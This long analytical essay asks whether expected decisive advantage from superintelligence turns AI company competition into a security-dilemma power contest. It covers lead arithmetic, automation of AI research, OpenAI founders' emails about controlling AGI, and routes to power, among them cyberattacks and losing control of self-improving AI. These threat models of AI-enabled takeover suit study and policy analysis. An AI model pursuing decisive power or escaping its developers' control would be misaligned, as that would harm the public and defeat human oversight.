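# Whether expected decisive advantage turns AI market competition into a contest over power

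## The question and the ideas behind it

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, staff, computer chips and investors. In most technology markets the runner-up does well enough. Two firms that sell similar accounting software, for example, can both prosper for decades. But several leaders of AI companies have said that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability may gain a lead that nobody can undo. If two companies each believed this about the other, coming second would look like a permanent defeat rather than a smaller share of sales. The question is whether that belief makes the companies compete for control rather than profit and fear one another as rival states do.

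Writers on international security have drawn this contrast for states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts it most bluntly, saying that the first mover in an ordinary research or patent race gains market share, while the first to reach human-level AI will dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that a player in a winner-takes-all game might build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, which nobody in a normal market would do, because the winner alone collects the prize while everyone shares the danger. Both works are about governments, and applying their reasoning to two companies under the same laws is a further step.

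### AGI, superintelligence and the companies

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectually demanding work at least as well as people can, but companies and scholars define it differently. In its charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher bar, requiring AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Without a shared definition, companies racing to build AGI cannot agree on when the race is over. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but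 left users to judge for themselves. His announcement did not end the competition, and Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week.

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it in almost the same way in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many leaders at the top laboratories believe they will. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, superintelligence might follow soon after AGI because AI systems that help with AI research would produce better systems, which would do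 the research better still.

Most claims about an unbeatable lead concern superintelligence rather than AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) study a possible race between states. They focus on superintelligence because the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest there. They note that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from having it first.

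A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it because they worried about where the technology was heading. Google does most of its frontier work at Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. The other American contenders include Meta and Elon Musk's AI business, which he founded as xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered its AI projects into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and said he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way", as The Spectator Australia reported. China's developers are the main foreign rivals, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command there, so the argument below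 concerns the American companies first.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above the parties that could make and enforce rules for them, rather than disorder, its everyday meaning. Two states can be at peace, trade heavily and have friendly relations, yet still be in anarchy, because neither can appeal to such an authority if the other becomes hostile.

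In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described a consequence of anarchy that he called the security dilemma. Groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire more power to protect themselves. That makes the others less secure, and their preparations for the worst give the first group new reasons to worry. This can happen even if nobody wants conquest. Herz wrote of the dilemma of "men, or groups, or their leaders", so his idea can also apply to companies, provided that they really do lack a higher authority.

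Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the version of the dilemma that most later writers use, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his naval example, Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that such a navy could only be a weapon against Britain. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was directed against Britain, but says the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade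 and colonies were to the British fleet.

Jervis contrasts the security dilemma between states with life inside a country, where a person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone except burglars. He also set out conditions that make the dilemma milder or more severe, such as whether attack is easier than defence.

Jervis's second case is closer to business because it concerns railways. In 1903 a British army memorandum weighed whether to build a line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built, and be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, each would spend a good deal of money and end up roughly where it started. The author recommended building. He never considered that neither side might build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A railway is an ordinary civilian investment,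 and it alarmed the army only because of what a rival might later do with it.

### The argument in five premises

The case that AI companies are in a comparable position runs as follows.

1. Leading developers expect the first company to build superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in economic or strategic power so large that neither rivals nor governments can undo it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is stricter, and means enough power for complete world domination.)
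2. They act on that expectation.
3. The expectation moves their aim from profit to control, or to denying control to others.
4. Each company then sees a rival's progress as a threat.
5. No authority can reassure them.

The conclusion is that market competition becomes a contest over power.

The opening premise concerns what people believe, and it can hold even if the belief is mistaken. Jervis makes the general point that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. So the reasons for doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), such as the inability of present security to stop states from stealing a leader's models, count against a decisive advantage but not against the premise. Evidence that developers expect several companies to stay within reach of one another indefinitely would count against the premise. The existing support for it is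 weaker than it may look. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) advises readers to assume that developers are rational people who believe that winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate, but only for the purposes of a legal argument. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned of a future in which power lies with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". He plainly expects superintelligence to bring power, but the future he describes has several powerful companies rather than a single winner.

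Talk of this kind also helps companies raise money and hire, so the second premise needs evidence of its own. Conduct that any ordinary growing company would have chosen counts against the premise, or at least fails to support it. Altman concedes that some of OpenAI's behaviour looks weird, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which he attributes to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the principles partly as a rationale for unusual business moves. An expectation of decisive advantage would also explain the purchases, as would a large bet on future demand. Only a choice that makes poor commercial sense on any reasonable forecast would distinguish between these explanations.

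The shift from seeking profit to seeking control is probably the hardest step to establish, because companies could race recklessly for profit alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety, which might represent the state of research on keeping AI under control, advances at a fixed rate between those two. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. When the hazard is neither very low nor very high, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which both firms race and one in which both keep to a safe pace. Since these firms can race without wanting power over anyone, a company's haste is poor evidence of its leaders' aims.

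A sacrifice would be better evidence. The premise would gain support if a company gave up profit to gain control or to keep a rival from gaining it, and would lose support if a company gave up control it could have kept. OpenAI's charter promises the second kind of sacrifice, saying that OpenAI would stop competing with another project that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. Honouring that promise would be strong evidence against a wish for control. But the promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, so OpenAI could still try hard to keep AGI away from everyone else. The premise as worded allows for this motive too. Katzke and Futerman similarly assume that states race in order to survive, even if they have no wish to dominate.

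The fourth premise requires executives to see a rival's advance as a danger to their company's independence, or to the public's, and not just to next year's revenue. If they respond to a rival's new model only by cutting prices and improving their own product, the premise looks false. The crowded launch week of September 2026 fits that pattern of ordinary competition. Days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders as torn between slowing down, at the risk of falling behind, and pressing ahead, at the risk of losing control of the technology. "Falling behind" could mean losing sales or something much worse, and the argument depends on which the leaders mean.

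The claim that no authority can reassure AI companies is false if taken literally. They have courts, police, contracts and regulators above them, much as Jervis's householder does. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so these companies do not operate in a state of anarchy. The premise makes more sense as a narrower claim that a government may be able to punish a company but unable to assure its rivals that it is not about to gain a lead they cannot close. Segal gives two reasons for this: the laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and a laboratory with superintelligence might have the means to seize power outright. An agency that could inspect every large training project and halt any of them would count heavily against the premise. The AI leaders whom Axios described were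 urging governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, which suggests that they think such an authority is missing but possible.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"A contest over power" can mean two different things. On the strong reading, the companies' leaders want the kind of power that states hold, and products and revenue are the means to it. Some scholars use similar language. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites work that treats the influence of AI companies as a new form of empire, and Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Private investors in the United States put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, by Segal's figures, against roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government invested in non-defence AI research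 in the 2025 fiscal year. But this evidence concerns how much power the companies have, while the strong reading is about what their leaders want. A company can gain a great deal of power as a by-product of selling things, as railway and oil companies once did.

The weak conclusion is that fear of a rival's control adds to ordinary commercial motives without replacing them. A memo that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent to staff in April 2026 shows how the two can mix. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, she accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion and of building its story on the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI". Both charges are useful to a sales chief, and the second may be only a slogan. The weak conclusion holds only if some people with influence over the company's decisions believe the second charge,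 and that belief changes choices they would have made differently for profit alone.

The weak conclusion also requires less of the argument to be true. Leaders who cared only about money could still lose all of it if a rival gained lasting control over the market and the law. The expectation of a decisive advantage could therefore be enough to make them afraid, even if their own aims did not change.

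## What a decisive advantage is and whether AI could give one

A company's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. People who say that someone will "win" the AI race may mean that the winner will be ahead for a few months, own the market, stay ahead permanently, or be able to rule the world. Plenty of evidence supports the milder outcomes, but people can easily mistake it for evidence of the extreme ones.

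### Four rungs

The weakest advantage is a temporary lead, in which one company has the best model until others match it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into a single index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, ranked first for about a year. The longest lead since then was slightly more than three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

Market dominance is a lasting hold on most of a market's profit, still subject to law and to competition from new entrants. Google, for example, has kept most of the search market for about two decades, but in 2024 an American federal judge ruled that it had broken antitrust law to maintain its monopoly, and chatbots now give people another way to look things up.

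A stronger advantage is a lead that rivals cannot close even with their best efforts. A company with such a lead could still pay its taxes and obey court orders. The lead becomes a decisive advantage only if governments cannot undo it either.

The strongest kind of advantage is what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what is sufficient depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from every present and future attack.

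The American nuclear monopoly shows why that matters. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it is harder to say whether this temporary lead was decisive while it lasted. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that it would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle that, but the Soviet Union did blockade West Berlin in 1948, when it had no bomb of its own, so being able to destroy Soviet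 cities did not let the United States control the Soviet government. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. A company is much more like such a group than like a superpower.

A company with a secret superintelligence is the hardest case to classify. On the day it finishes training the system, it has a lead of unknown length and no market dominance, since it has not sold anything. If the system improves itself faster than rivals can improve theirs, they may never catch up. The company has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can direct the system and the system can overcome every government that objects. Secrecy helps the company because nobody will try to stop a system they don't know about. But it also rules out selling the system's work widely, buying chips in bulk or building factories,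 which are the ordinary ways to turn a technical lead into power.

### How a lead could compound

In most industries the follower has the easier job because it can see what worked. Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, could reverse this. Suppose one company trains a model slightly better at AI research than its rival's. It uses the model internally before releasing it, so its staff test more ideas each week than the rival's staff. Some of those ideas work, so the next model arrives sooner. That model can take over tasks that only people could do before, which speeds up research again. The rival goes through the same stages later, so at any given time it has worse tools.

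Grace pointed out that until AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A company keeps the benefit of compounding improvement to itself only once its own AI is the main source of its progress.

The size of the resulting gap depends on how fast capability grows. Capability has no natural unit, but one common measure is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that this measure doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on an earlier trend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later, which amounts to three doublings.

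If two companies follow the same exponential path, and one is some months behind, then the ratio of their capabilities at any moment is

capability ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

The formula follows from counting how many times capability doubles during the lag. A follower six months behind is half a doubling behind if capability doubles yearly and six doublings behind if it doubles monthly.

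| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |

At the four-month doubling time, a company six months ahead would have a model that handles 34-hour tasks while its rival's model handles 12-hour ones. That lead would be worth a lot of money but would fall far short of control of the world. The ratio between the two task lengths would stay the same as long as both companies kept improving at this rate.

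The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's grows if progress speeds up. Suppose capability doubles yearly until AI takes over most of the research, and monthly after that. The leader reaches that point six months before its rival, when it is 1.4 times as capable. By the time the rival gets there, the leader's capability has doubled six times and is 64 times the rival's, though its lead is still six months.

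A lead that rivals cannot close also requires the leader to improve faster than they do. Suppose two companies start level, but the leader's capability doubles every four months and the rival's every six, because the leader's AI does better research. After two years the leader has doubled six times and the rival four. The rival is then a year behind, and falls another six months behind every year.

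The path could also flatten. If both companies run into the same limit, such as a shortage of chips or new ideas, the rival reaches it six months after the leader and the ratio falls back to one. A leader that expects this has limited time to turn its advantage into something lasting, which gives even a well-meaning company a reason to act quickly, probably before it understands its own system well.

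### How much of their own research the companies have automated

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code rather than its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

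The company's experiments are more informative than its line counts. In one, it asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

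Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models to suggest a better step. A separate Claude model that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. When the researcher's next move had already been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the 64% figure mainly shows that Claude can often spot a mistake, which is useful but far short of being able to run a research programme.

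OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a different measure. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a hopeless idea count as a full workday, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called it "research output". OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

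When only part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI made 80% of a project instantaneous and the other 20% took as long as before, the project would finish only five times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human review of code is a new bottleneck, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

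Anthropic's formal assessments of its models are also restrained. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and in line with the expected trend. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5, whose research abilities are comparable to those of Mythos 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks that AI writing more code shows that it is helpful rather than "a great leap". He is right that lines of code prove little, but the jump from 3 to 52 in the speed test seems more than merely helpful.

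These disclosures show the early steps of the compounding process. At least two rivals have automated a good deal of their research at about the same time, so the disclosures do not show one company pulling away. The automation probably speeds up progress at all of them. For one company to gain a lead that rivals cannot close, its automation would have to become much better than theirs and stay better.

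### From capability to power

A company whose AI does research 64 times as fast as its rival's does not have 64 times the money, soldiers or votes. It must first turn that faster research into something other people cannot ignore.

Research is the most direct route. Anthropic expects AI that can automate AI development to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, so the leader might design better drugs, materials or weapons years before anyone else. But those designs would have little effect until someone tested and built them.

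Economic growth could pay for everything else, but the required gains are enormous. In the 2014 discussion that Grace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. He said that if its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold rise, to $10 trillion, would give it a modest fraction of world output. The largest developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and one that spends $50 billion would need only a 200-fold rise to reach $10 trillion. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal or can overpower the armed forces. Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in taking everyone else's.

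Cyber operations are faster because they need no factories. An attacker with much better AI could steal rivals' models, spoil their training runs or disrupt communications and payments. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in its first weeks of use on important software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks by themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one such test, an attack on a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulations have no active defenders, so they are easier than a well-protected target. A successful attack on a power grid would give the attacker a means of blackmail, but the attacker would still need people to keep obeying afterwards.

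Military power is the hardest route to a decisive advantage because several states have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that the leader in AI might need new kinds of weapons, or far better strategic decisions, to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrent. AI could also help someone make biological weapons, but those could cause mass death without giving anyone the means to govern the survivors.

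All these routes take time, and they may take longer than the lead lasts. If a fleet of advanced drones takes two years to build and the lead is six months, a rival will have equally good designs long before the fleet is ready. An attack on computer networks might be finished before the lead ends, but it would also alert everyone to the leader's capabilities.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

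*Against racing to AGI* doubts that any single step in capability would give a company power over rivals one step behind. In its example, a company at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but a rival at level 29 could still defend itself or retaliate. A small lead would then bring little advantage, however advanced the leader's AI was. Defenders of decisive advantage reply that self-improving AI could pass through many levels in the time its rival needs for one, as in the case where a six-month lead turns into a 64-fold ratio. The paper responds that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the system, and that very rapid self-improvement makes it more likely that nobody does. This gives a company good reason not to count on victory, but it does little to reassure rivals, who lose whether or not the company keeps control of its AI.

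Physical bottlenecks may also keep an AI lead from becoming a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI would turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, and robotics is progressing too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. Anthropic makes a similar point about civilian life, where even a very intelligent system cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting. But cyber operations avoid most of these delays, and Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow recursive self-improvement. Slow construction also matters much less to a company whose lead keeps growing, because it can wait. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection if the lead is six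 months but a weak one if rivals cannot close it, unless the bottlenecks also slow AI research itself.

A state that expects to fall permanently behind could sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres before the leader gains a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* holds that nobody can currently prevent such an attack by a well-resourced adversary. But the attacker has to identify its target, and Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. *Against racing to AGI* also concedes that sabotage would probably delay progress rather than stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. A rival company can't bomb data centres itself, so the threat of attack protects it only if some government acts in time.

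Followers can also narrow the gap by copying. They can steal the leader's model or train their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would stop the most determined states. A leader could improve its security, perhaps with AI's help, and prevent distillation by keeping its best model away from customers. A thief would also need the chips and skill to run and improve the stolen model.

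### How far apart the developers are

The leading American developers were very close in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scale works like chess ratings, and the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

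Tests of harder work show larger gaps that close quickly. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on its intelligence index, compared with 61 for the best models from OpenAI and xAI. Eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied it (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

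The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 46 points on its index, and the next developer's model had 35. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model of that name at 57, probably on the same version of the index, and OpenAI has already replaced that model with a newer one.

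Public tests may make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. For example, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Independent British testing then found the model's cyber capabilities far behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

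These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. A company that keeps its best system for its own research could be further ahead than they show, and that kind of lead is the most likely to compound.

### How far the belief is warranted

Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that any developer already has a lead its rivals cannot close. Leads among the top companies last weeks or months, and at the recent four-month doubling time, a three-month lead means a capability ratio of about 1.7. Such a lead could become much more important if AI chose research directions as well as carrying out the research, and if the gains did not soon diminish. No one has shown that this will happen or ruled it out. To dominate the world, the leader would also have to keep control of its AI and overcome nuclear-armed states before its rivals caught up. It is reasonable to treat a decisive advantage as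 a serious possibility, but the evidence does not support expecting one from finishing first.

The narrow gaps between companies suggest that none has already won, but they may also make the belief in a decisive advantage more influential, because several companies can each imagine being first, or second, to reach the point where progress speeds up. An executive who puts the chance of permanent defeat at only 10% may still spend heavily to avoid it. Several founders have said they expect a decisive lead, and if they mean it, that expectation can shape what their companies do even if no such lead ever appears.

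## What AI founders have said about getting there first

Company leaders can have reasons to say that nobody will catch the first company to build superintelligence, whether or not they believe it. Investors pay more for a share of a company that they expect to gain such a lead, and governments are more willing to keep chips from a foreign rival if they think a lead could last. A statement is therefore better evidence of belief when the speaker stood to lose something by making it. Private statements are also somewhat better evidence, but an email to a donor can be as much of a sales pitch as a speech.

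Founders mostly describe what would happen if a rival or a foreign state got there first. A founder who fears that a rival would rule the world evidently thinks somebody could, but his fear is little evidence of what he would do in the same position. An executive who denies wanting to rule the world may still expect that someone will be able to, while one who predicts many winners disagrees with the argument's first premise.

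The fullest private record comes from OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded it, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, and the case made years of emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date. Both sides were selective. Musk's lawyers looked for signs that the others had deceived him, while OpenAI published messages that showed his early support for a for-profit company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The founders probably never wrote down some of their frankest conversations. In February 2018, when Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, pressed him to do something about DeepMind, he replied that it was "best to talk by phone".

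### Fear of Google, 2015 to 2017

In May 2015 Altman, then running the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman did not say why it shouldn't be Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, but his preference makes sense only if it matters a good deal who develops AI first.

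A month later Altman suggested a governing board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use its technology for the good of the world, and where it was not obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman wanted AI to empower individuals and called a distributed future the safest one, but his plan let five wealthy men decide the unclear cases.

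Musk complained that DeepMind wanted a future in which AI was concentrated rather than distributed. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) shows that in November 2015 he proposed calling the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was answering a question from Brockman about salaries, and told him to raise them. Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors did not give, so his alarm was likely to cost him money, which makes it more believable than the same words in a speech. However, none of the emails quotes anyone at DeepMind expressing such a philosophy, so Musk's description is not evidence of what DeepMind planned.

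He thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Even at those odds, he wanted a "high sense of urgency" at OpenAI.

Some of the warlike language described ordinary competition for staff. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman passed on to Musk a rumor that DeepMind would make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it", and said DeepMind seemed ready to "go to war". He responded by offering everyone at OpenAI another $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

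By 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing what it could gain by being early. Sutskever, its research director, wrote in July that it needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He was asking Musk for help with money, so he had a reason to make the potential gains sound large. Still, this is a rare case of a founder describing a decisive role for his own organisation rather than a rival's.

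Later that month Musk shared an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and outlined a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then, at an unspecified date, to a "government project". If he meant it, he did not expect a private company to hold the most powerful AI on its own indefinitely.

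### The negotiation over control

The founders wanted a for-profit company because computing was becoming too expensive for donations to cover. In the summer of 2017 they began to discuss who would own and run it. Sutskever and Brockman drew up a table of proposed shares that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11.01% each. Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%.

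The board mattered more than the shares because it would hold the power. The Verge reports that Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk wanted to appoint four directors. Four of seven votes would have given him a majority, whereas three of six would only have let him block decisions. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members, or 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would have given him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

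Musk's proposed rule for adding directors made his promise to give up his majority hard to rely on. A new member would need the consent of all but one of the existing members, so any two could keep a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could have refused every candidate and kept their majority. He may have meant to give it up, and he wrote that if everyone else on the board were against him, "we should probably lose". But the terms he described did not require him to let the board grow. In 2026 Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

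The others had already objected by late August, when Zilis summarised for Musk a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company. Zilis's account is secondhand, but Sutskever and Brockman soon made the same demand themselves.

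On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiation had shown absolute control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They expected that as the company came closer to AGI, he would decide to keep his control, whatever he intended now.

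Musk had argued that the others' greatest power was that they could always leave. In most start-ups he would have been right, because the company needs its best researchers. Sutskever and Brockman answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They added that since all of them worried that DeepMind's Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

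They asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also criticized themselves, writing that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions and had not pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough.

This email is the best evidence in the record that founders believed in a decisive advantage, because in it Sutskever and Brockman admitted something discreditable about their own motives to the organisation's main donor, whose money manager had already held back a quarterly payment of $5 million. It was also a negotiating move, and founders who want a larger say have good reason to call a partner's share dictatorial. But Sutskever and Brockman said that to work with Musk they would give up their equity and personal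 control and accept being easy to fire, so a bigger share for themselves was probably not their only aim.

Nine minutes later Musk answered, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. They could either leave or continue as a nonprofit. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

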